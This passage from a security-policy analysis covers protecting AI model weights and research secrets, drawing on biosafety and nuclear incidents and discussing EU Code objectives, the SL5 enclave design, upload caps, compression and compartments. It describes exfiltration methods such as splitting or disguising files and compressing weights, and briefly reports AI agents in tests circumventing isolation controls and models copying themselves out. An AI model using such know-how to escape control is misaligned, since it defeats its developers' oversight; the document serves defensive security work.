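The same calculation shows a weakness in the sample objective for copying weights, which gave security staff one hour to learn of an attempt. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second, so an alarm after an hour would come too late to stop the theft. Over a link limited to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, and detection within an hour would leave ample time to respond. A time limit for detection therefore has to be judged against the shortest time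 in which the attacker could finish, and the objective should also limit how long the laboratory takes to cut the connection.

### Three failures

On 3 August 2007, the British government confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious livestock disease, on a Surrey farm near the Pirbright laboratory site. Laboratories used the strain, but it was not known to be circulating in animals. The Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial both worked with it at Pirbright, under the UK's strictest category of containment for animal diseases.

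*Final Report on Potential Breaches of Biosecurity at the Pirbright Site 2007*, by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, concluded that live foot-and-mouth virus had probably entered the drains in waste from Merial, a vaccine manufacturer at the site. During heavy rain, the virus probably leaked into the soil through damaged pipes and unsealed manholes, and vehicles from building work then probably carried it off the site. Merial treated its waste before releasing it into the drains, but the final treatment took place at the far end of the pipes, so waste in the pipes could still be infectious. Merial, the Institute for Animal Health and the agriculture department had disagreed over who was responsible for maintaining an important stretch of pipe. The outbreak reached eight infected premises, and Sir Iain Anderson's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007: A Review and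 Lessons Learned* (2008) put its cost at £47 million to the government and more than £100 million to the livestock industry.

The missing objective was to keep every route out of containment sealed until the material is harmless, and to make one named organisation responsible for each part of the route. AI laboratories have similar routes. For example, a failed disk from a rented data centre may still hold readable weights while it waits for a contractor to destroy it, and the laboratory, the data-centre owner and the contractor may each assume that another is tracking it.

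On 5 June 2014, a scientist in a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them for an experiment. The scientist put a sample on a culture plate, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent extracts from the bacteria to laboratories with weaker containment. On 13 June, someone noticed bacteria growing on the plate, which had stayed in the incubator for an extra week. CDC announced that about 75 employees might have been exposed, and later counts were slightly higher. Nobody fell ill.

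CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014) found it very unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone had been exposed to live bacteria. The sample on the plate had spent only 10 minutes in the acid, whereas the extracts that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours. But the scientist did not know whether the extracts were safe when they left. According to the report, the most important cause was the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. CDC co-writes the US biosafety manual, so a lack of access to guidance can hardly explain the error.

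CDC had a procedure for moving material to weaker containment, but nobody had shown that the treatment or the 24-hour check worked for anthrax. Nobody had tested whether the procedure met the objective that nothing moves to weaker protection until a validated test shows it is harmless. AI laboratories make the same decision when they reuse a disk after deleting weights from it, or give wider access to a compressed copy they believe is too degraded to be dangerous.

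Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They painted slogans and hammered on the outer wall of the building that stores much of the US supply of highly enriched uranium, but they did not get inside.

The US Department of Energy's Inspector General examined the response in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12 National Security Complex* (2012). Sensors raised alarms, but cameras that could have shown the cause had been broken for about six months. Guards had become used to false alarms, and some who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers. One contractor employed the guards and another maintained the security equipment. Federal officials had known about the repair backlog, but some believed they should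 not interfere in how the contractors ran the site.

Y-12 had objectives for detection and response, and expensive measures for both. It had not tested the complete sequence, in which an alarm sounds, someone identifies the cause, and guards stop the intruder in time, even when some equipment is broken. An AI laboratory that only checks whether its monitoring software produces alerts would make the same mistake. Its objective should cover the time until a person understands the alert and acts, and should specify how long a monitor may stay broken before work with the weights stops.

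### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear site can detect the theft of a large amount of uranium by weighing its stock and comparing the result with its records, although measurement error can conceal small thefts. Copying model weights leaves nothing missing, which makes weights more like pathogens than uranium. A scientist can take a speck of a culture and grow more of it while every vial stays in its place, a danger that became widely known after the anthrax letters of 2001. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. His opinion isn't based on a documented theft, but an outsider would find it very hard to disprove.

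Responding after a theft is also less effective for model weights, because they can be copied. The IAEA lists locating and recovering missing material among the aims of nuclear security, and border guards can search for uranium with radiation detectors. A laboratory that recovers one stolen copy of its weights cannot know whether the thief made another. AI laboratories therefore have to invest more in prevention, and in stopping a transfer before it finishes, than nuclear practice would suggest.

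Uranium can sit in a vault for years without losing its value, but a model's weights earn money and advance research only while they are running, often on thousands of chips that serve customers over the internet. Nuclear-style vaults suit old checkpoints and backups, but the most valuable model is usually the one in use. Pathogen laboratories are a better guide to protecting that model, because their staff must handle the microbe to learn anything from it. However, these laboratories don't sell the public remote access to the microbe, so they face no equivalent of an attacker who learns from a model's answers.

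The largest difference is that an AI system can look for gaps in its containment and try another when one is sealed, whereas a virus escapes only if it happens to reach a gap. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that AI agents in the company's internal tests circumvented the controls that isolated them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have long worked on the risks of nuclear power and other technologies, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

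Containment does not depend on whether a model has volition. A program that tries a thousand routes because its instructions were badly chosen is as likely to find an open one as a program with its own motives. Biosafety levels do not account for a material that tests its own barriers. A design basis threat can include insiders, but it normally treats the attacker as separate from the material being guarded. In an AI laboratory, the model can be both the attacker and what is being guarded, so the description of the attacker has to include what the model can do.

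Experts can determine the hazard of a nuclear material from physics and that of a familiar microbe from medical records. AI laboratories have to estimate the hazard of a new model from tests, and the estimate may be too low if the testers did not find the most effective way to use the model. The hazard can also rise after the tests if someone connects the same model to better tools.

### A hazard scale for AI models

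Despite these differences, a US proposal of November 2026 would base AI rules directly on both fields. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no sponsor, has three parts:

- A common hazard scale would set levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national-security and health agencies would write it together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.
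- Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, so that they could check whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse.
- AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need risk assessments and independent tests before use. Companies that knowingly hide serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

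The scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. The department categorizes a facility by its radioactive contents and the harm a release could do if the safety systems failed, while a biosafety level is a set of precautions. An AI scale would need both a rating of each model without its safeguards and a list of protections for each rating. Rating the model without safeguards is particularly sensible when the concern is theft, because a thief who has the weights can remove the model's refusals.

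The first argument for such a scale is that AI companies do not have a shared one. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) described promises of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place", which AI companies had begun to adopt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies and lists capability thresholds and security for model weights among their common elements. But each company sets its own thresholds, as Google does with the capability levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), so a customer or regulator cannot assume that two companies' thresholds mean the same thing. Researchers have had to supply their own criteria to compare companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the companies on 65 criteria that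 draw on nuclear power, aviation and finance.

By early August 2026, the US government had finalised its own framework for testing AI models before release. The framework is voluntary and confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results. The proposal's complaint that AI has "no common measuring stick" is therefore fair if it means a public one. A laboratory's board, insurers and customers cannot use a secret scale to judge how much protection a model needs.

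The main argument against a scale is that nobody yet knows enough to write it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe, and doubts that anyone can truly certify a model as "safe". This is a strong objection to certifying models as safe but a weaker one to a scale of hazards, which only has to rank models well enough to assign protections. If a new microbe closely resembles one that needs BSL-4, laboratories handle it at BSL-4 until they have enough data to decide otherwise. An AI scale could use the same rule, although it would be expensive, because almost every new frontier model would start near the top.

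A scale may also lose its meaning as models improve. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft rating system for jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models and tools already offer. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* points out, a zero in 2026 may therefore mean something different from a zero in 2028. A hazard scale could avoid this by rating what a model can do, regardless of what else is available. But how much protection a model's weights need depends partly on what else is available, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one the public can download. The agencies could keep the hazard rating fixed and revise the required protections.

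The speed of AI progress makes this harder. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 2.4 times as long during the six months that the proposal allows for writing the scale.

The proposal also has two gaps when compared with the nuclear and biological precedents. It does not include a design basis threat, so two laboratories with models at the same hazard level could prepare for very different thieves. It also does not explain whether a model would get one level or three. A model that is excellent at cyberattacks but shows no sign of evading control needs strong protection against thieves and only moderate containment, while a less capable model that often evades control may need the reverse. Separate ratings would work better, as the IAEA separates theft from sabotage.

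Anthropic has proposed a single threshold instead. Under its draft federal bill, the government could stop the release or use of a model only if it could foresee that the model might soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would need a court order, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A court can apply one threshold more easily than a scale with several levels. But the threshold doesn't help a laboratory decide how well to protect a model that falls below it. It also applies to release and use, whereas a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them.

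Neither idea is close to becoming law. President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and he could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections, so they would need the votes of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

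## Objectives against the theft of weights and research secrets

A laboratory can protect its weights even if governments have not agreed on a hazard scale. Appendix 4.2 of the European Commission's code has six objectives for "unreleased model parameters", which together cover a weight file from the disk to the chip that runs it. "Unreleased" means that the company has not published the weight file, so the objectives also cover a model that millions of people use through a website. Four more objectives, in Appendix 4.3, cover the software and people that work with the weights while the model runs.

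The SL5 standard is meant to stop much stronger attackers and adds further barriers, including a cap on outgoing bandwidth. Such barriers are not enough to protect research secrets, which are too easy to pass on, so these secrets need their own objectives.

### The EU Code's six objectives for weights

The first objective is to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the default measure is a secure registry of all the devices and locations that hold one. A laboratory cannot guard or delete a copy it has lost track of. Copies accumulate quickly because training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from which it can restart after a hardware failure. Saving one checkpoint an hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 copies, not counting backups. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the US think tank Foundation for American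 Innovation, points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model and finds that existing security standards do not cover checkpoints well enough.

A registry contains only the copies that somebody registers. An engineer may forget to record a checkpoint saved to a test server, and a thief won't record a copy. The laboratory therefore also has to search its own storage for weight files and compare the results with the registry, although this search won't find copies already moved outside the laboratory.

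The objective of preventing weights from being copied to unmanaged devices relies on access checks and alerts on the devices that store the weights. The alerts work only if the monitoring software recognises the file. A thief can avoid them by splitting the weights into pieces, encrypting them and sending them out disguised as routine logs. A thief with administrator rights on the server may also be able to switch the alerts off. Inspecting traffic in a training cluster is difficult because, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, the internal networks that connect AI chips have no points at which to inspect data and carry so much of it that ordinary monitoring may be infeasible.

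Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit. The default is at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to keep keys out of reach of ordinary software. Someone who steals an encrypted disk can't read the weights, because there are too many possible keys to try. But every server that runs the model must be able to decrypt the weights, so an intruder who controls such a server can have them decrypted too. With encryption, a laboratory therefore has to guard the keys and the servers allowed to use them, rather than every disk.

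Another objective requires the laboratory to decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A server that fails or goes to a contractor for disposal then has no readable weights on its disk. The protection fails if other software writes the memory to disk, as many systems do automatically after a crash. It also doesn't stop an administrator from reading the memory while the server is on.

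The default for protecting weights during use is confidential computing. The processor runs a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which the operating system and the administrators cannot read. Through attestation, the hardware can also give a remote computer cryptographic proof of which program is running there. Confidential computing is the only one of the six defaults designed to protect weights from someone who already controls the server's operating system. However, the EU Code requires it only "as appropriate", and current chips have gaps that strong attackers could exploit.

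The remaining objective is to prevent unauthorised physical access. Only people who need to be in a data centre may enter, and staff regularly inspect the site for intruders and unfamiliar devices. Those allowed in include electricians and repair technicians, who may work for the landlord if the building is rented. A small device planted the day after an inspection can stay in place until the next one.

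Suppose a criminal group takes over the administrator account of one server that runs the model. The registry is still accurate, the disks are still encrypted and nobody has entered the building, but if the server lacks confidential computing, the group can read the weights from memory. Of the six objectives, only the one against copying could still stop the group, and the group may be able to disable the alerts it relies on. A laboratory can therefore fully meet the other five objectives and still lose its model to an ordinary attack.

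### Hardening the interfaces

An interface to the weights is any way for people or software to use them, such as the program that answers customers' questions or a researcher's debugging tool. A hardened interface allows only the uses that somebody needs. For instance, it might return text but never the weights.

The first objective in Appendix 4.3 is to prevent unnecessary access. The laboratory explicitly authorises each program and person, requires multi-factor authentication, and checks these authorisations at least every six months. An employee who changes teams the day after a check could keep access for almost half a year unless the laboratory removes access when people move. The next objective is to reduce the risk of software flaws and leaks through a thorough review by a security team, an automated review, or both. The automated review must match the strictest one the laboratory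 uses for other sensitive code, so a laboratory whose existing reviews are weak can meet this requirement with a weak review.

Another objective is to reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts by limiting how many people have access through unhardened interfaces. The EU Code gives no maximum, so an auditor needs the laboratory's own limit to test against.

The most promising objective is to reduce the risk of exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of the weights out of the laboratory. One way to do this is to limit the output rate. If an interface sends each account at most 100 bytes per second, a thief with one account needs 317 years to extract one terabyte, but a thief with 1,000 accounts needs only 116 days. Limits on individual accounts therefore don't protect the weights unless the laboratory also limits total output. An intruder who controls the server can also remove limits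 set in software.

### The SL5 design

Thiergart and colleagues start from an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. It can include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted lines. The weight enclaves are inside this network and contain the systems for training, running and fine-tuning the model or studying its internal workings. Researchers do most other work elsewhere in the network, where AI models can also write and run experiments in confined environments. An intruder who takes over a researcher's computer is therefore inside the air-gapped network but still outside the enclaves.

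The draft allows the AI chips in an enclave to run only signed code, and the laboratory must test each program before signing it. It also bans interactive coding there, so an intruder who steals a researcher's password cannot type a command that copies the weights. The ban also prevents researchers who are studying a model's internals from typing a command, seeing the result and trying another. Having to test and sign each new program could turn an afternoon's exploration into weeks of work.

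The most demanding part of the design concerns the AI chips, or accelerators. In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose computer called the host loads data and programs onto the accelerators, so whoever controls the host can usually reach the weights. The SL5 accelerator treats its host as a possible enemy:

1. The accelerator proves its identity and shows which firmware it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built into it.
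2. The sender encrypts the weights so that only the accelerator can decrypt them.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory and decrypts the weights there.
4. It runs signed code on them.
5. It encrypts any data that leaves the protected memory before the host can touch it.

The accelerators also encrypt the data they send each other, so a probe on a cable between two chips picks up nothing readable. The host still schedules the work but handles only encrypted data.

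### What current confidential computing does not protect

The SL5 design requires the accelerator to isolate memory and verify code by itself, and no laboratory can simply buy an accelerator that does this. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor for both functions. An attacker who breaks that environment may defeat the accelerator's protection as well.

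Commercial confidential computing also isn't designed to stop physical attacks. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers and mainly fears hackers and curious administrators, but a state can bribe a technician to attach a probe. The weights must be unencrypted inside the chip while it computes, so the computing cores and their memory are attractive targets. The SL5 draft therefore requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted. It also warns that a backdoor installed during manufacture can bypass all of a chip's other security features.

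An attacker could get data out of even a perfectly sealed chip by combining authorised operations. The draft lists as an open question whether accelerators that meet all its requirements will arrive soon enough. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), whose rankings had input from more than 20 leaders and experts, places confidential computing for key AI components fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

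Until such hardware exists, protection during use depends partly on the building. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in an area with protected systems. It also requires racks in the enclaves to weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. A laboratory that relies on confidential computing needs one objective for remote attackers who control the host and another for people who can open the server. Current products would meet only the first, and a single objective to protect weights "during use" would hide that difference.

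### The bandwidth cap

A cap on outgoing data works even if all of these defences fail to keep attackers away from the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, proposed the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Unlike most stolen secrets, model weights are very large files, and the text a model produces is small by comparison. A narrow enough connection could let the text out but make stealing the weights impractically slow, even for an attacker who controls every server behind it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

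The SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce the cap at the boundary of each weight enclave, so that hostile software inside cannot raise it. It does not specify the limit, which should be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker. The invented figures below show why the limit matters for a model with one terabyte (a trillion bytes) of weights. The last column assumes that each token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step, takes two bytes.

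| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if the thief compresses the weights 16-fold | Tokens per second that fit under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MB per second | 5.8 days | 8.7 hours | 1,000,000 |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 500,000 |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 7.2 days | 50,000 |
| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 5,000 |

Copying 1 TB of model weights at 1 MB per second takes 11.6 days. A cap of 10 kB per second increases this to about 3.2 years, by which time the model may be obsolete. These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection and that nobody notices.

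The cap must apply to the combined output of all enclaves that hold the same model. If ten enclaves each hold a copy and can each send 1 MB per second, a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in about 28 hours. The cap also does nothing to stop distillation, because distillation uses the model's answers, which the connection is meant to carry.

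### Conflict with large-scale use

The last column of the table shows how a low cap limits service. A service that produces a million tokens per second needs 2 MB per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could steal the weights in under six days. With a cap of 10 kB per second, the model could serve only about 100 simultaneous users at 50 tokens per second each.

Roy Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* makes the same point with estimates for OpenAI. It puts the company's output at roughly one terabyte of text a day and the size of a frontier model at about one terabyte. A cap on outgoing data just high enough to serve OpenAI's customers would therefore delay a thief by only about a day. The estimates are rough, but the conclusion would hold even if they were several times too high or too low.

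If OpenAI capped its outgoing data, an attacker who used the whole cap could steal the weights in 24 hours, but every user's request would fail. A reader who commented on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* objected that someone would notice this, and Rinberg agrees. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity that the laboratory keeps for busy periods. If that is 5 per cent of the total, the theft takes 20 days instead of one. A cap therefore works much better if the laboratory also counts the data that leaves and compares it with the answers that users received.

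Rinberg, whose co-authors include Keri Warr of Anthropic, reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to prevent the theft of weights. A laboratory can therefore run a large commercial service with such limits in place, but Anthropic's use of them does not show how long they would delay a thief.

An SL5 network has no outside connections, so a model inside it cannot serve the public over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues designed the network for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and gets more value from using its model internally than from selling access. Internal use can still strain the cap. 20,000 AI agents each sending 50 tokens per second out of the enclave would need the same 2 MB per second as the commercial service.

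The draft suggests several ways to send less data out of the enclave. A laboratory can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers, or add up results inside and send only the totals. It can have the strongest model write a short research plan and let weaker models outside carry it out. It can also move the systems that need the most data into the enclave, although each adds more code to test and sign, and more places for a flaw.

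### Conflict with training across sites

Training one model in several places needs far more bandwidth than running it. In the usual method, each group of chips works on different data and calculates a gradient, or correction, for every weight. The groups then combine their gradients, often every few seconds. At two bytes per gradient, a model with 500 billion weights produces a terabyte of gradients for each exchange. Sending that much data at 1 MB per second would take 11.6 days.

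Each SL5 enclave must therefore fit in a single facility, and no two enclaves may have a direct network connection. Any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a disk in a guarded van. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. They speculatively suggest that sites could instead train separately and exchange gradients by disk once a day.

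A van that carries one terabyte a day averages 11.6 MB per second, more than ten times the cap in this example. Someone could also use the van to steal the weights, since a disk large enough for the gradients can hold the model. Laboratories that use disks for bulk transfers therefore have to protect them with encryption, escorts and careful records, with or without a cap. The draft includes a question for outside experts about whether long-distance lines could ever be secure enough against the most capable states. If they could, the disks might be unnecessary.

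### Compression helps both sides

A thief needs only a working copy of the weights, not an exact one. Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that attackers could make a language model's weights up to 16 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would cut the time for a theft from months to days. Laboratories also compress models, but they need the result to run quickly. A thief can use slower methods that produce a smaller file, then decompress it after the theft. With 16-fold compression, a cap on outbound data that seemed to delay a theft by 3.2 years would delay it by only 72 days.

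The thief will not always gain so much from compression. If the original file uses 16 bits for each weight, 16-fold compression leaves an average of one bit per weight. A laboratory that already stores its weights in eight bits has probably removed some of the redundancy. Still, the cap should be based on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing, because a cap based on the size of the laboratory's own file is too high.

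*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a laboratory could also compress its outputs and lower the cap accordingly. If the service in the example compressed its text tenfold, it would need 200 kB per second instead of 2 MB. Copying one terabyte would then take 58 days, or 3.6 days if the thief also compressed the weights 16-fold, which is faster than if neither side used compression.

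A more radical idea in the same paper is to put a weaker model between the strongest model and the user. The weaker model writes the full answer and sends the strongest one a few questions that need only very short replies. Ten yes-or-no answers take ten bits, whereas a 500-token reply at two bytes per token takes 8,000. Laboratories could then apply the strictest caps to their most capable models. The user would get the weaker model's answer with some corrections from the strongest one, which may be good enough for many questions but not for the hardest ones.

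*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences. It recommends limiting transfers between systems inside the laboratory too, because otherwise an intruder could quickly move the weights to a less protected server and try to send them out from there. The paper also suggests making the weights harder to compress and adding forensic watermarks, hidden marks that could help a laboratory recognise its model after a theft.

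A control objective for the cap can require that an attacker who controls every computer in the enclaves for a year cannot send out enough data to make up the smallest usable copy of the model. For one terabyte of weights and 16-fold compression, this allows about 2 kB, or 1,000 tokens, per second across all enclaves. A laboratory that finds this too strict can assume a shorter period, but only if it has good reason to believe it would discover the attacker sooner.

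### Compartments for research secrets

These measures do little to protect research know-how. None of the EU Code's 25 objectives mentions it, although general measures such as network access control help protect it. The SL5 air gap covers research as well as weights, but researchers do much of their work outside the enclaves, where the bandwidth cap does not apply. Even inside, the cap of 2 kB per second is high enough to send out a short description of a new training method almost instantly.

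The main alternative is to limit how much any one person or computer can reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation the central organising principle for protecting research insights. A laboratory divides its secrets into groups, such as new model designs, methods for preparing training data and ways to run models cheaply, and gives each employee access only to the groups their work requires. The theft of one group of secrets then reveals only part of what a rival would need.

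The example of an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, illustrates the five insight security levels. Dr Chen chooses training data. Another team has found a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power, and she needs to know how its efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What a thief who takes over her account or systems can reach |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the full recipe | The files of every team |
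| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
| ISL3 | A cleared colleague prepares a summary without the recipe's techniques, and monitoring software records the transfer | The same, but broad requests to other compartments trigger alarms |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to her copy | The same, even with full control of all her team's servers, because each compartment has its own encryption keys |
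| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; staff carry the summary between separate buildings on a disk | The same, with no network connection to any other compartment |

Most of the benefit in this example comes at ISL2, when Dr Chen stops receiving the full recipe. The higher levels make that restriction harder to get around. At ISL2, enforcement depends on managers' discipline, whereas at ISL4 the operating system tracks files derived from the secret and blocks unauthorised copies.

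Four control objectives would fit this approach:

- An attacker who controls any one employee's account and devices obtains secrets from at most one compartment.
- Nobody outside a named list can assemble a complete training method from the files they can open.
- Every transfer between compartments leaves a record of what moved, who approved it and who received it.
- If a secret document appears outside the laboratory, security staff can tell whose copy it was.

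Auditors can test these objectives even though nobody can count the people who remember an idea. An auditor can pick an employee at random, open everything that employee's account can access, and check how much of a training method is there.

The same limits have to apply to AI systems. A coding assistant that can search every team's files removes the separation between compartments, as does a model trained on all of the laboratory's secret research, which may repeat the material to anyone who asks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that laboratories control the use of secrets as training data from ISL2, and ban AI coding assistants that run outside their own systems from ISL4.

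Compartments cannot protect an idea that outsiders can work out from the finished product. Summaries of compartmented work can also reveal its secrets. For example, if the secret is that one unusual type of data makes training far cheaper, a summary of how efficiency depends on the data may give it away.

### The cost to research

Research often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams, and compartments make this harder. The colleague who writes Dr Chen's summary has to guess which facts matter to her. If the recipe interacts with her data in a way that neither of them expects, there may be nobody able to notice.

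Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose a minimal burden and ISL3 to start constraining daily work noticeably. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how the whole organisation operates. At ISL5, researchers could not work on secrets from home, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. They could not belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and security rules would stay in force even if systems broke down. The experts in the study mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against states and very expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the expense.

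A rough calculation shows how much compartments could add to a laboratory's computing needs. If they slowed its algorithmic progress by a fifth, the computing power it needs for a given result would halve every ten months instead of every eight. After 40 months, there would have been four halvings instead of five, so the laboratory would need twice as much computing power as it would without compartments. A laboratory that spends billions on computing could lose more this way than from the theft of a minor technique.

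The laboratory can reduce the burden by protecting fewer secrets. Two of the properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to describe insights can help it choose which ones. Shelf life is how long an insight stays valuable before rivals discover it or something better replaces it. Transferability is how easily the insight can be used in other models and on other hardware. A trick that rivals will probably find within weeks, or that works only on one company's chips, seldom justifies more than the informal limits of ISL2. A general method that could give a rival an advantage for years may justify ISL4, despite the delays.

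A laboratory has to decide which secrets to protect before it builds, because the choice also affects the design of its buildings. The SL5 draft uses only part of the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. How much of those rules a laboratory needs depends on whether it wants to protect research know-how as well as weights and keys. Soundproof walls do little to protect weights, but they may be essential for protecting conversations about how to train the next model.

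## Objectives for staff, suppliers, data and code

Encryption, compartments and bandwidth caps all rely on people and things the laboratory has to trust. An engineer with the right keys can decrypt the weights. A chip can arrive from the factory with a backdoor, and training on a few pages of text from the internet can change how a model behaves. A laboratory needs staff, chips and data, so its objectives have to limit the damage any one of them can do.

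### Dual authorisation

Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. NIST's dual authorisation control leaves each organisation to list the actions it covers. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations that involve protected models or the keys that encrypt them. For any operation on weights, they require at least one of the two people to be a custodian, the most thoroughly vetted kind of employee.

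Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model to a backup. She files a request naming the file and the destination, a custodian reads and approves it, and software makes the copy. The SL5 draft also allows a stronger version called split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a cryptographic key and neither part works alone. An administrator who controls the approval software could skip the approval step but could not supply the missing part of a key.

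If one employee in 1,000 would betray the laboratory, a pair chosen at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing two traitors. But real pairs are seldom random: a spy who can choose the approver will choose a friend, and a manager can put pressure on a subordinate. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The rule can also fail when both employees are honest, for example if the second person approves everything unread or if an intruder has taken over both accounts.

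Senior staff need the rule at least as much as junior ones. In *AI Integrity*, a paper on secret changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that executives often have authority to override security controls and can explain unusual access as a business need. A suitable objective is that no single person, including an administrator or the chief executive, can copy, alter or release a protected model, even with full control of their own account and devices.

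The dual-authorisation objective should not cover emergency stops. NIST cautions against dual authorisation where safety depends on an immediate response. A guard who sees model weights being sent out of the building should be able to cut the connection without a colleague's approval.

### The SL5 sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft assigns every job in the laboratory to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access it gives to protected models and critical systems. These levels are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, which grade the protection of a whole laboratory, so a laboratory at SL5 would have staff at all five sensitivity levels. US federal agencies similarly grade jobs on three levels, based on how much a person in the job could damage national security, according to eCFR's *§ 1400.201 Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*.

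| Level | What the SL5 draft requires, in addition to the levels above |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background questionnaire; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; a confidentiality agreement |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and with referees; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems; special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

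The questionnaire is modeled on Standard Form 86, the US security clearance form, but the company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The company rescreens everyone at intervals that shorten from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if they move to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern. A team from security, legal and human resources can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

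Only SenL-5 staff may enter protected areas without an escort. These areas also have a two-person rule, so keeping one open around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week. That requires nine custodians on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays or time spent escorting repair technicians. A laboratory under pressure to fill those posts may be tempted to lower its standards for the people who can do the most harm.

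### The EU Code's insider objectives

Appendix 4.4 of the European Commission's code has four objectives on insiders. The first is to protect weights from people who take a job at the laboratory to gain access to them. The default measure for this objective is a background check on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access. The laboratory must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, reduce the risk of sabotage to the training and use of models, and guard against models copying themselves out of the laboratory.

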